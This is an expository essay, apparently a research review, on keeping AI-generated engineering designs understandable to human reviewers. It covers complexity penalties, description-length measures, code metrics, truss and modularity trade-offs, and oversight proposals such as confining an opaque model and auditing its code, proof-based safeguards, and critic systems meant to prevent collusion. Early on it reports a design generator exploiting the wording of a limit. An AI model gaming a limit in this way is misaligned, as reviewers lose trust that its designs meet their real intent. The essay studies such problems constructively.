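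Hard limits tend to produce designs that barely meet them. Astra's best stent met the limit on its inner width by only 0.003 mm in the simulation, which is less than the variation from rebuilding the same design. The wording of a limit can also leave a loophole. In the pilot work, Astra sometimes proposed a longer stent, which shortens by a smaller percentage without any real improvement, so the researchers wrote the limit on shortening in millimetres. A limit on the number of parts would have a similar weakness, because a generator could merge several simple parts into one intricate part.

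A penalty sets no upper limit on complexity. A very complicated design can still be selected if it performs well enough, so the restriction is weakest where complexity improves performance most. The engineer also has to choose the penalty weight λ before knowing how performance trades off against complexity, or else run the search several times.

Both forms also need a C that tracks what people find hard to follow, and a poor choice can leave the problem unsolved. Flint discusses an attempt by Mike Wu and colleagues to train neural networks for medical predictions with a penalty that favoured networks whose answers could be imitated by a small decision tree, which doctors can read. But the penalty affected only the network's answers, so the network's internal workings could be as opaque as before. On one task the tree and the network disagreed in 10 to 15% of cases, and the tree can't explain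 the network's answers in those cases.

### Filters and rewriting

A filter rejects finished designs that reviewers can't follow, without changing the generator, so it works even on a generator that somebody else built and won't modify. But if one design in 200 is readable, reviewers will look at 200 on average for each one they accept, and the rejections don't improve the search unless somebody feeds them back into the score.

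Rewriting is an attempt to make comprehensible the designs that a filter would discard. Flint expects this to be much harder than making designs comprehensible from the start, and cites work by Chris Olah and colleagues on neural networks that recognise images. By 2020, after years of work, researchers could identify parts of a network that detect curves or car wheels, but they were still far from explaining a whole network. Rewriting can also reduce performance, as when the physicists' simplified neutron-star detector lost half its sensitivity. A written explanation doesn't affect performance, but it may persuade people without being true, an objection Flint takes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin.

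Rewriting a design is easier when only the format has to change. Starostina and colleagues rebuilt Tosca's best reshaped mesh as an ordinary CAD model, and the strain score rose only from 0.1276 to 0.1295, well within the noise. Engineers can edit the rebuilt model, but rebuilding it doesn't show them why the shape works.

### Proposals for safer generators

Several researchers have proposed ways to build such restrictions into AI development. Some proposals would change how the generator works, while others would accept an opaque generator but restrict what it may deliver.

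Flint's proposal restricts the generator's method. *Search versus design* calls for research into automating design, so that design can use growing computing power as effectively as search does. The system would produce each artifact with an accurate explanation, and would shape the artifact to make the explanation easy to write. The artifacts could still be complicated. A 3D printer, for example, is hard to understand on sight, but a good manual makes it manageable.

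In 2020 Flint had no method for this, and thought the hardest part to automate would be factorization, the step that rearranges a working design into parts with short descriptions. Language models now routinely reorganise and document code, which is a good part of what Flint asked for. But their descriptions can still be wrong, so somebody has to check them against the code.

Segerie and Gédéon's "constructability" proposal would restrict what the generator produces. An opaque language model, confined to a laboratory, writes other AI systems in plain code. It adds each feature as a small change that people and other models can review, and only audited code leaves the laboratory. Where plain code isn't good enough, the systems may include small neural networks with narrow tasks. The confinement limits what the language model can reach, but nobody has to understand how the model works.

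The researchers tested the idea on recognising photographs of flowers. Separate small networks looked for petals, the disk in the middle of the flower, leaves and stems, and another network combined their answers. The combined system was right 76% of the time on a balanced test, against 92% for an ordinary network of similar size, so it made three times as many errors. But the researchers could trace an error on one image to the disk detector, and replace the petal detector without a noticeable loss of accuracy. The system was a rough prototype, and a more careful version might lose less accuracy.

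The proposal depends on whether a highly capable system can consist of separate, readable parts, which Segerie and Gédéon treat as the central uncertainty. One of their encouraging examples is the chess program Stockfish, which gained more than 700 rating points between versions 1 and 10 while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. But in 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network to judge positions because it made the program stronger, so chess is now a better example of plain code being replaced by a hybrid.

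*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) focuses on the generator and doesn't require its products to be inspectable. It proposes dividing design work among separate AI services, none of which has a goal beyond its own task. One discusses the client's wishes, another turns them into technical specifications, and a third generates, simulates and scores candidates. The services store new designs in a shared library for later projects to reuse, which would encourage conventional designs without requiring them. Other systems screen the results before anyone builds them.

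Drexler wants AI systems to screen proposals for risks, failure modes and perverse consequences, and to report them to users and regulators. Such a system could warn that anyone could turn the fusion generator into a bomb, even if the user never thought to ask. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler describes competing AI systems that propose plans, other systems that criticise them, and people who make the choice. The essay argues that these opposing roles make collusion unlikely, so the whole can be trustworthy even if no single component is. This is a reasonable answer to collusion, but systems with similar training could also overlook the same hazard without colluding.

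Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), restricts the product by asking for proof in place of human understanding. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, sets out the original plan:

1. AI systems help human experts write a mathematical model of the surroundings in which the product will operate, and a specification of what counts as safe. A specification might cap the probability that the product injures somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
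2. An opaque AI system searches for a proof that the product meets the specification.
3. A checking program, simple enough for people to verify, confirms the proof.

The product can be a neural network that nobody understands. People audit the model and the specification instead, so both have to be in a language people can read. Unlike a set of tests, a proof covers every case the model describes.

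The proof is only as reliable as the model and the specification. A model that treated the cells of Thompson's chip as simple on-off switches would have left out the behaviour that made the circuit work. A proof that the fusion generator produces power safely would not cover bombs unless the specification did. Dalrymple plans to monitor products in use for readings that don't match the model, and to switch to a more cautious backup controller when the main one can't pass verification. Segerie and Gédéon doubt that models of reality can be accurate and detailed enough for these guarantees to be reliable. They also think writing legible code should be orders of magnitude easier than proving it safe.

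In November 2025, ARIA dropped the programme's plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. According to an interview published by ARIA (2025), it did so because the programme's leaders expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon without extra help. ARIA moved the effort to tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs, and says the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. These are sensible places to start because engineers can describe the surroundings of a program or a digital circuit far more completely than those of a machine that works among people.

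## Simplicity penalties and what people can understand

A complexity penalty needs a measure of complexity. Information theory has measures that apply to anything a computer can store, but they were not meant to predict whether an engineer can follow a design.

### Measuring a design in bits

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it, in some fixed programming language. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than a full list of the results would print them.

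The minimum description length principle is a more practical relative. Peter Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives a simple version called the two-part code. To explain some data D, choose the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data given the hypothesis. For a design, H can be a general pattern and D the full drawing, so L(D|H) covers the exceptions to the pattern.

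Suppose a metal strip has 64 positions, each either drilled or solid. A generator returns a strip with a hole at every second position, with two exceptions. In the language, "alternate" takes 10 bits, the number of exceptions takes 6, and the position of each exception takes another 6.

| Description of the strip | Bits for the pattern, L(H) | Bits for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern, every position listed | 2 | 64 | 66 |
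| Alternate, with two exceptions | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| A longer rule that also produces the exceptions | 40 | 6 | 46 |

The strip's description length in this language is 28 bits, the smallest total. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that the first term acts as a complexity penalty, since a longer hypothesis has to save at least as many bits in the second term as it adds to the first. Astra's best stent had a similar form, with a few shared shapes and some individual corrections.

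The total depends on the language. With a 3-bit word for "alternate", the strip would need only 21 bits. An object's Kolmogorov complexities in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them. The difference hardly matters for an object with a very long description, but a translator can be longer than the whole description of a small part, so the choice of language can decide which of two brackets counts as simpler. The total also depends on precision, since giving a length to the nearest micrometre takes about 10 more bits than giving it to the nearest millimetre.

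No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly for every object. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all possible strings in order and print the first with a complexity above a billion bits. But that short program would be a description of the string in far fewer than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. Engineers can find only an upper limit on a design's complexity, by compressing the design as well as they can. An ordinary compression program finds no pattern in the digits of pi, although a short program can print them. The two-part code avoids this problem by considering only a stated class of patterns, which is why *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (2021) calls minimum description length a computable approximation of Kolmogorov complexity.

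### Short designs that are hard to follow

Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that all update together at each step. A white cell turns black if the cell to its right is black. A black cell stays black unless both its neighbours are black. Eight bits are enough to pick this rule out of the 256 of its kind. Yet Matthew Cook proved that, with a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation a computer can. So no general method can tell, for every starting row, whether a given pattern will ever appear. A reviewer could learn the rule in a minute and still have to run it to find out what it does.

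In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure that treats such cases differently. The logical depth of an object is roughly the time its shortest programs take to produce it. A blank page is shallow, and so is random noise, because the shortest program for noise just copies out a list. The row that Rule 110 reaches after a billion steps may be very deep. Depth reflects the work of tracing a design's behaviour better than length does, but it can't be computed exactly either, and it counts a machine's steps rather than a person's. A sorting program may take billions of steps on a long list, but a programmer who knows why each pass works doesn't need to follow them.

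A long description can also be easy to understand. The wiring plan of a large office block would take many bits to describe, but an electrician can check it floor by floor because every part is familiar. *Search versus design* points out that people reason easily about social situations that are very complex by any abstract measure, but need training to grasp a ring, a structure in abstract algebra with a short definition.

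Flint therefore proposes measuring a design by the length of its shortest description in terms of concepts that a particular person already has, without counting the definitions of those concepts. If an engineer knows a catalogue of 1,000 standard parts, naming one takes about 10 bits however intricate it is inside, and naming 200 takes about 2,000 bits, not including how they are connected. A new part has to be described in full, so conventional designs score as simpler.

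Flint gives no method for measuring this. It would require an inventory of each reviewer's concepts, which differ between people and grow with training. The proposal also doesn't solve the problem of depth. Every word in the description of Rule 110 is familiar, so the rule scores as very simple, but a reviewer still can't foresee its behaviour.

Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, made a similar measurement on mathematical formulas. One copy of a small language model, Llama 3 8B, explained a formula in words, starting at the lowest of five levels of detail. A second copy tried to rebuild the formula from the explanation alone. If the two formulas gave clearly different results on any of 200 test inputs, the first copy explained the formula again in more detail. The second copy eventually rebuilt a matching formula in 84% of 250 runs.

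The number of symbols in a formula correlated only weakly (0.28) with how much detail its explanation needed, accounting for about 8% of the variation. This may be partly because the formulas were all short, at 3 to 17 symbols, and the model's results were inconsistent. On four of the five data sets, the level of detail needed varied more between repeated attempts at one formula than between different fitted formulas. The experiment also had no human readers.

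### Code metrics tested on programmers

Software researchers have tested measures of this kind on people. One of the oldest, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through a program. Others count lines, comments or the words in variable names.

Simone Scalabrino and colleagues tested whether 121 measures could capture how understandable code is. Some of the measures described the documentation or the developer's experience instead of the code. Developers read pieces of Java code, reported whether they understood them, and answered questions that checked their understanding. None of the measures was accurate. Combining several helped, but not enough. According to *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020), other researchers reanalyzed the data and found correlations that were statistically significant but small.

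The same paper tested a newer measure, cognitive complexity, on about 24,000 evaluations of 427 pieces of code from earlier experiments. Cognitive complexity adds a point for each break in the straight flow of a program, and extra points when one break sits inside another. A flat menu of ten options scores about ten on cyclomatic complexity but one on cognitive complexity, where three nested loops score much higher than the menu. People took longer to understand code with higher cognitive complexity and rated it as harder. Results were mixed on whether they also answered questions about it less accurately, which matters more than reading speed to a reviewer looking for hazards. *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability* (2023) compared the two measures and found that both modestly predicted how understandable junior developers judged code to be.

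These modest correlations are a weak basis for a penalty because they would probably weaken if a generator were penalised for a high score. The programmers in these studies read code that people had mostly written for other people to read. A generator could lower both scores by replacing a series of plainly labelled choices with one large table of numbers, which has no branches but is harder to read.

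### Penalising the length of an explanation

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, set out the decision-tree penalty that Flint criticised. It is closer to human effort than the code metrics are, because it counts the steps a doctor would take to work through a prediction by hand. The method, called tree regularisation, has three steps:

1. Fit a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to the network's current answers.
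2. Count how many questions the tree asks on average before it reaches an answer.
3. Multiply this number by a weight and add it to the network's error, so that training reduces both.

The number of questions changes abruptly as the network's parameters change, so gradient descent can't use it directly. The team trained a second, smaller network to produce a smooth estimate of the number from the first network's parameters.

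They tested the method on records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They measured accuracy as the chance that the network assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. When the trees needed only 2 to 10 questions on average, networks trained with the method were 5 to 10 percentage points more accurate than networks with a standard penalty on the size of their settings. They were usually also more accurate than decision trees trained directly on the records. When people want short explanations, penalising the length of the explanation seems to reduce accuracy less than penalising a cruder kind of complexity.

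Across 12 tasks, including tests on HIV treatment and speech, the tree and the network agreed in 81% to 93% of cases. A sepsis specialist looked at two of the trees. One predicted which patients would need a ventilator and relied on measures of breathing, which the specialist found sensible. The other predicted deaths in hospital, and it rated some young patients with no organ failure as high risk and others with organ failure as low risk. This was a useful warning, but hospital deaths were also the task with the lowest agreement, 81%, so the odd rule might have come from the tree alone. The specialist had no easy way to tell, because the network itself was still opaque.

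A follow-up paper, *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019), used a separate tree for each of several predefined groups of inputs, because a single small tree often can't predict well for all inputs. This kept the explanations simple without losing accuracy.

### What simpler trusses weigh

Structural engineering gives some of the clearest figures for how much worse simple designs perform, because theory supplies the best possible result for comparison. For a truss, which is a framework of straight bars that meet at joints, a theory from 1904 gives the least material that can carry a given load, but reaching that minimum may take infinitely many bars.

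Fairclough and Gilbert (2020), in *Layout optimization of simplified trusses using mixed integer linear programming*, measured how close a truss with few joints can get to the minimum possible material. For one problem, they laid out a grid of 99 points and considered all 4,851 possible bars between pairs of points. An optimisation program set the thickness of each bar to minimise the total material, with zero thickness meaning no bar. A yes-or-no variable for each point let the program limit the number of joints. A final step moved the joints off the grid to save a little more material.

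The table shows how much material two structures use beyond the theoretical minimum. The first is a cantilever, which sticks out from its supports and carries a load at the far end. The second is a span supported at both ends, with two loads applied at different times.

| Joints allowed | Cantilever | Span |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.5% | 58.1% |
| 7 | 3.9% | 8.4% |
| 9 | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 1.6% | 4.1% |
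| No limit | 0.8% (20 joints) | 1.2% (45 joints) |

A seven-joint span has 38 fewer joints than the 45-joint one and needs only about 7% more material. Removing two more joints requires much more material. If a regulator limited both structures to five joints, one would need moderately more material and the other far more.

As with the three invented brackets, a fixed penalty per joint misses some of the cantilever designs. No penalty, whatever its size, selects the designs with seven, nine or ten joints, but a hard limit on the number of joints does.

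Requiring a simpler design can also increase computing time. The program solved the span in 6 seconds with no limit on joints, but took more than 38 hours with a limit of 31. It was much faster with lower limits, and found the best seven-joint span in under a minute.

Some complexity is only a by-product of the search. He and Gilbert (2015), in *Rationalization of trusses generated via layout optimization*, began with an intricate cantilever that used 0.75% more material than the theoretical minimum. Adding a notional extra length to every bar, which penalizes short bars, produced a simpler truss at 1.49% above the minimum. Moving and merging the joints of the original truss also simplified it, but reduced the excess to 0.23%. The first search could place joints only on a grid, so it had approximated good positions with clusters of small bars, and simplifying those clusters saved material.

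The penalty on short bars did worse when the truss also had to carry its own weight. The penalised design was more complicated and about 10% heavier than the one with moved joints. Fairclough and Gilbert explain that this kind of penalty discourages short bars, not large numbers of bars, so its effect on complexity depends on the problem.

Both papers dealt with whether people could build the trusses. Fewer joints do not always make a design more familiar. With a limit of eight joints, the best design for the symmetrical span was lopsided, roughly half of the seven-joint design attached to half of the nine-joint one. An engineer might well find a symmetrical design with more joints easier to check. Fairclough and Gilbert also point out that the simplest structure for the span might be a plain beam, which is less efficient and could not be represented in their program.

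### Short formulas and missing terms

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of measurements. Many programs penalise the formula's complexity, usually measured by the number of symbols it contains.

Longer formulas generally fit better. *InsightSR* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, the typical error fell steadily as its program used longer formulas. The program, guided by a language model, also recovered 95% of the equations exactly, so a preference for short formulas can work very well when the true law is short.

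How much accuracy a short formula loses also depends on the program that searches for it. *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024) found that two programs, Operon and ITEA, fitted physics data best, and that Operon's formulas were shorter than ITEA's. In *Call for Action* (2025), Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues compared 25 methods on 24 data sets and found that none was best on all of them. Measuring the trade-off with a single program may therefore overstate how much accuracy people must give up for a short formula.

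A short formula can also fit extremely well and leave out something important. One of Mayrhuber and colleagues' data sets comes from a formula for the impedance of a simple circuit, its opposition to alternating current:

√(R² + (ωL − 1/(ωC))²)

R is the resistance, ω the frequency of the current, L the inductance of a coil and C the capacitance of a capacitor. The search program returned ωL every time. This formula has three symbols and accounts for 99.7% of the variation in the data, but it leaves out the resistor and the capacitor.

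A reviewer who trusted the short formula would think the capacitor didn't matter. In the full formula, the coil and the capacitor cancel out at one frequency, called resonance, where the impedance falls to R alone and the current can surge. The short formula fit the data very well because the data contained few cases, if any, where the missing terms made much difference. Hazards often arise in rare conditions, so a length penalty can remove the terms a safety reviewer needs to see. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports a similar problem in a large comparison of methods, which often produced small, accurate formulas that missed the true equation.

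*Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) questions whether penalising length is the best way to make formulas transparent. It instead proposes rules for how a formula is built, and finds that 86% of the physics equations in the Feynman collection already satisfy one of them. That rule is therefore unlikely to exclude many good formulas in physics, though it could exclude more in other fields.

### Simple designs among the near-best

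Cynthia Rudin of Duke University argues that simple models can replace most opaque ones with little or no loss of accuracy. Many different models fit a finite set of data about equally well, and one of them is likely to be simple.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, call these near-best models the Rashomon set, after the film in which four characters describe the same crime differently. Let E(f) be the error of a model f on the data, and let f* be the model with the lowest error. The set contains every model f for which

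E(f) ≤ E(f*) + θ

where θ is the extra error that the user will accept.

A large Rashomon set doesn't necessarily contain a simple model. The proof that one exists relies on assumptions about how well simple models approximate complicated ones. Suppose every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ, and the error changes by at most K per unit of distance. Then some simple model has at most Kδ more error than the best model. If Kδ is no larger than θ, that simple model is in the Rashomon set.

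This partly answers Flint's point that tidy designs are rare. If one model in a million is near-best and simple models are scattered at random among all models, then three million simple models have about a 95% chance of including at least one near-best model. This holds even if tangled models outnumber simple ones by trillions to one. The argument would fail if simple models were concentrated where performance is poor.

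Semenova and colleagues found encouraging evidence in 52 public data sets. As they allowed more complicated decision trees or polynomials, the error on the data fell at first and then levelled off. But even when researchers can prove that a simple model exists, they still have to find it, and searching for the best one can be extremely slow. The argument has also been less successful for images. Flint notes that Rudin's own image-recognition networks display similar training images as justification for their answers, but their early layers remain opaque.

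The slack in Rudin's argument comes mainly from limited data, which leave it uncertain which prediction model is best. Physical design lacks that source, because a light truss and a heavy one aren't equally good however much data is collected. Its slack has to come from elsewhere, such as simulation errors, manufacturing variation, or a customer who doesn't need the last few per cent of performance. Trusses have plenty, since Fairclough and Gilbert found different layouts for the same span that used within 0.2% of the same amount of material. The stent had some too, because correcting individual crowns improved the score by less than its noise.

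Gravitational-wave detectors seem to leave less room for simplification. Changing a single setting can drastically change their performance, so K is enormous and a nearby simple design may perform terribly. This fits what happened when physicists simplified the neutron-star detector by hand and its sensitivity halved.

Semenova and colleagues suggest a quick check before a long search for a simple model, which is to compare the results of several standard methods. Similar accuracy suggests that the near-best set is large. Engineers could do the same with design generators by giving the same requirements to several unrelated search programs. If the programs return different designs with similar scores, a simple design of about the same quality probably exists. If one design scores far better than the rest, a simple design may have to give up some quality, or the other programs may have searched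 badly.

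## Modular designs and what they cost

Limiting the number of parts is one way to make a design easier to review. A reviewer can also cope with many parts if few of them affect each other, so a rule could require generators to return modular designs.

### Two trailers

Ulrich (1995), in *The role of product architecture in the manufacturing firm*, defines a product's architecture as the scheme that assigns its functions to physical parts. In a modular architecture, each part has one function, each function has one part, and the parts are not coupled. Two parts are coupled if a useful change to one forces a change to the other. An architecture is integral if parts share functions or are coupled.

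Ulrich compares two designs for a cargo trailer. In the modular one, a box keeps the weather off the cargo, a bed carries its weight, springs hold up the structure, wheels pass the load to the road, and a hitch connects the trailer to the vehicle. The integral trailer has no separate bed or springs. Its shell has slotted upper and lower halves, and the strip of material between two slots bends like a leaf spring. The cargo hangs on straps from strips in the upper half, and a strip in the lower half holds the axle. Altering the shell to keep out more rain could also change how the trailer rides.

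Coupling can spoil a design that otherwise looks modular. If the box grips the edge of the bed in a slot, a thicker bed for heavier cargo needs a new box. Ulrich points out that two parts that touch are almost always coupled to some extent, since heating one by 1,000°C would force a change to nearly any neighbour. In practice, coupling matters only for changes that somebody might want to make. Most products also mix modular and integral architectures. A tyre's internal design is highly integral, but a trailer maker can treat the tyre as a module.

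### Counting the pairs

Engineers record which parts affect which in a design structure matrix, a square table with a row and a column for each part. *Tradeoff between Modularity and Performance for Engineered Systems and Products* (Hölttä, Suh and de Weck, 2005) uses a version in which a mark means that two parts touch or pass power or information to each other. The matrix below covers five parts of the modular trailer, assuming that the box, hitch and springs attach to the bed and the wheels attach to the springs.

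| | Box | Hitch | Bed | Springs | Wheels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | – | | × | | |
| Hitch | | – | × | | |
| Bed | × | × | – | × | |
| Springs | | | × | – | × |
| Wheels | | | | × | – |

Each connection appears twice, once on either side of the diagonal. Five parts make ten possible pairs, and only four of them connect.

Suppose a machine has 12 parts and any part may affect any other. A reviewer has to check 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. If the parts form three modules of four, with one interface between each pair of modules, the reviewer checks six pairs inside each module and three interfaces, for a total of 21 checks. The reduction grows with the number of parts. A machine with 120 parts has 7,140 pairs, but dividing it into 12 modules of ten parts reduces the total to 606 checks, with 540 pairs inside modules and 66 interfaces.

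This count favors modular designs by treating an interface as no harder to check than a pair of parts. Sinha, Suh and de Weck (2018) say in *Correlating Integrative Complexity With System Modularity* that dividing a system into modules redistributes its complexity so that developers can manage it better, but doesn't necessarily reduce it.

The saving depends on modules affecting each other only through their interfaces. In the 12-part machine, the reviewer checks three interfaces instead of the 48 pairs of parts in different modules. If a motor in one module warms a sensor in another, the reviewer misses that effect. If the heat reaches every part, the reviewer has to check all 48 pairs, and the count goes back up to 66. Vibration can spread in the same way through a shared frame, and electrical noise through a shared power supply or the air. Some cells in Thompson's evolved circuit affected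 its reliability even though they had no connection to the rest of it, so a matrix of the wiring would have shown them as harmless.

A more careful matrix helps, such as the one in *The Power of Integrality* (Fixson and Park, 2007), which scores each interface separately for mechanical forces, materials, energy and signals. But someone still has to think of each kind of interaction and know where it occurs. Ulrich describes the final testing of a modular product as mainly a search for unexpected interactions.

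### Why power makes modules harder to separate

Daniel Whitney, an engineer at MIT, had research sponsors who wanted mechanical designers to copy chip designers' methods. In *Physical Limits to Modularity* (2005), he argues that physics prevents this, mostly because mechanical products handle far more power than chips do.

A digital chip uses power only to carry information. A circuit that represents 0 as zero volts and 1 as five volts can read anything up to 0.5 volts as 0, so small disturbances disappear. A jet engine's rotor, by contrast, will explode unless engineers balance it to within about 0.01%. In machines like jet engines, side effects such as vibration can carry as much power as the main function, and they move between modules along paths engineers often can't predict. In a later MIT lecture, Whitney (2011) called these paths "undeclared interfaces" and said engineers often can't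 prevent them.

The parts of a chip also draw almost no power from each other, so a component that works alone will work the same way in a larger circuit. A turbine and a propeller load each other, so a test of one alone doesn't show how it will behave with the other attached. Whitney estimates that to make them as independent as two chip components, engineers would need a turbine the size of a house to drive a propeller the size of a small cooling fan.

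Whitney supports this with examples and physical reasoning rather than measurements across many products. But the argument also led to a testable prediction that chips would become less modular as they used more power. By 2005, processors gave off so much heat that laptop makers had to design the rest of the machine around it. Apple's G5 desktop had seven fans, and there was no laptop version. Chip designers who wanted top performance also had less use for standard cells, ready-made circuit blocks that are easy to combine but waste space.

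A rule requiring modular designs should therefore suit software and low-power digital circuits much better than engines. It would also be a poor fit for radio chips, because their metal shapes affect each other through electric and magnetic fields. Chenna's radio amplifier, whose odd-looking stages work well together, is a typical integral design.

### Where the performance goes

Modular products tend to be heavier and bulkier than integral ones, partly because separate parts duplicate structure. An ordinary motorcycle has a steel frame even though the metal casing around its engine and gearbox is already strong. Ulrich describes high-performance motorcycles with no separate frame, in which the casing holds the machine together. Whitney gives the example of the casing of a car's automatic transmission, which carries the driving load, holds the fluid, reduces noise and keeps the gears in position.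 Four separate parts for these jobs would weigh more and take up more room.

Joints add weight too. Whitney notes that the pins on a computer connector are much bigger than their tiny currents require, mainly because they have to survive people plugging them in. The extra size hardly matters in a computer, but oversizing a joint that carries an engine's thrust would add much more weight. Barriers that stop heat or vibration from passing between modules also add weight.

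Modules also waste space. To save space, the wheel, suspension, brake and wing of a modern car are packed together with barely enough clearance for the wheel to move, so even a slight change to the wheel cover can alter the flow of cooling air so much that the brake disc needs a substantial redesign.

Ulrich separates local performance, such as the brightness of a tail light, from global performance, such as fuel efficiency, which depends on the mass and shape of nearly every part. Modular designs can do very well on local performance, because a specialist can refine one part without distractions. Only an integral design can get the best global performance. Most designers compromise by using integral design where it matters most. The frameless motorcycle, for example, still has an ordinary modular ignition system.

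### Products with tight limits

If modularity makes products heavier and bulkier, designers would be likely to give it up when a product must be small and light. Hölttä and colleagues tested this by taking apart a desk phone, a mobile phone, a desktop computer and a laptop, all from around 1996 to 2000. They chose an old mobile phone that did little more than the desk phone, so that the two would differ mainly in the mobile phone's need to be small and light and use little power.

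They recorded the connections in matrices and calculated three measures of modularity. One of them, which they devised themselves, uses the matrix's singular values, a set of numbers that show how far a few patterns account for all the connections. With N parts and singular values σ₁ to σ_N in decreasing order, the index is

1 − (1 / Nσ₁) × Σ σᵢ(σᵢ − σᵢ₊₁), summed from i = 1 to N − 1

If seven parts all connect to each other, σ₁ is 6 and the rest are 1, so the index is 1 − 30/42, or 0.29. If the seven parts form a chain, the index is 0.82. Guo and Gershenson's measure rises with connections inside modules and falls with connections between them. A higher score on either measure, or fewer functions per part, means a more modular product.

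| Product | Singular value index | Guo and Gershenson's measure | Functions per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk phone | 0.87 | 0.59 | 4.07 |
| Mobile phone | 0.78 | 0.57 | 4.64 |
| Desktop computer | 0.87 | 0.68 | 4.43 |
| Laptop | 0.83 | 0.55 | 6.00 |

The portable product is less modular on all three measures, although the phones barely differ on Guo and Gershenson's. Hölttä-Otto and de Weck's *Degree of modularity in engineering systems and products* (2007) again found that products with tight weight or size limits tend to be integral.

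Two pairs of products are weak evidence, and the comparison shows what designers chose but not how much weight they saved. The laptop's matrix has 44 marks and the desktop's has 76, because the laptop has fewer parts and each does more. A reviewer who only counted connections would wrongly conclude that the laptop was easier to check.

Hölttä and colleagues also cite a projection for an integral design, Boeing's blended-wing aircraft. In an ordinary airliner, the wings provide lift, the fuselage holds the passengers and the tail helps steer. The blended-wing design used a single body that did some of all three. Boeing projected that it would burn 32% less fuel per seat than a conventional Airbus design for about the same number of passengers. If so, the conventional design would burn about 47% more fuel per seat than the blended-wing one. This was the manufacturer's own estimate for an aircraft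 it hadn't built, so the real difference could well be smaller.

### Measured losses in stiffness

Structural engineers have measured how much performance is lost with a narrower kind of modularity, in which a module is a tile with a fixed internal pattern that a designer can use in several places. In *Modular-topology optimization of structures and mechanisms with free material design and clustering*, Tyburec, Doškář and colleagues (2021) divided a beam into 384 square tiles. They calculated the ideal stiffness of the material at each point, grouped places that needed similar stiffness, and then used an optimisation program to shape the metal inside each kind of tile. All the designs used the same amount of material.

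The table shows the beam's compliance, a measure of how much it gives under load. Stiffness here is one divided by compliance.

| Kinds of tile | Compliance | Stiffness lost | Increase in peak stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.91 | 64% | 24% |
| 12 | 49.15 | 58% | 52% |
| 29 | 31.24 | 34% | 17% |
| 46 | 29.09 | 29% | 21% |
| No restriction | 20.69 | – | – |

These are large losses, and even the best modular beam would leave a reviewer with 46 patterns to study, though some are mirror images of each other. Some products can't be made from one repeated tile. In a flexible mechanism meant to turn a push into a pull, one kind of tile gave no movement, 11 kinds gave 31% of the movement of the unrestricted design, and 26 kinds gave 74%.

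The losses can be much smaller if the tiles are well arranged. *Modular-topology optimization with Wang tilings* (2020), an earlier paper from the same group, describes a truss with 24 tile positions and up to 16 kinds of tile. The researchers measured strain energy, which is lower in a stiffer structure. The best truss without tiles scored 61.9. They tried all 524,288 distinct symmetrical arrangements of tiles and found that the best scored 62.7, only 1.3% worse, while the average was 107.7. The best arrangement probably lost so little partly because it had little repetition, with 13 kinds of tile in its 24 positions.

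Trying every arrangement is impossible for larger structures, so the team also tested a genetic algorithm on the same truss. Its results averaged 67.4, or 8.9% worse than the truss without tiles. Relying on the genetic algorithm alone would therefore have overstated the performance loss from modularity about sevenfold. The team had only the genetic algorithm for a truss with 96 positions and an L-shaped truss with two loads, and its best designs were 17.0% and 45.4% worse than the unrestricted ones. The true losses can't be larger than these figures, but they may be much smaller.

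Using the same module in several products has a further drawback. *Topology optimization of modular structures with multiple assemblies* (2024) found that standard modules for aircraft shelves performed less well than designs made for each shelf, although reinforcements recovered some of the lost performance. Parts made for general use also tend to exceed what any one product needs. Ulrich's example is a standard power supply that provides slightly more power than necessary.

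All of these experiments measure the stiffness lost by repeating parts. A design can be modular in Ulrich's sense without repeating anything, as the trailer is, and requiring a generator to give each part its own function might reduce stiffness by more or less than repetition did. Repetition helps a reviewer by leaving fewer patterns to learn, and separate functions help by making each pattern easier to explain.

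### What modularity gives back

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark say in *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (2006) that engineers generally use modules to keep complexity manageable, to let people work in parallel and to prepare for an uncertain future.

Parallel work can save a great deal of labour. By Whitney's figures, about 300 people could design a microprocessor with three million parts in three years, while an aircraft with as many parts might take 5,000 people five years. Modularity explains only part of this difference. A chip also repeats a few kinds of component, while an aircraft has thousands of distinct ones.

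Modular products are easier to improve later because engineers can replace one part and keep the rest. Suppose a product has three parts, and redesigning any one of them is equally likely to improve the product by 10 points or worsen it by 10. If the parts are modules, engineers can keep the successful redesigns and drop the others, for an average gain of 5 points per part, or 15 in total. If the parts are integral, engineers have to accept or reject all three redesigns together. The combined change is +30 one time in eight and +10 three times in eight. The rest of the time it is negative and they reject it, so the average gain is 7.5. Over several rounds of improvement, a modular product could overtake an integral one that started out better.

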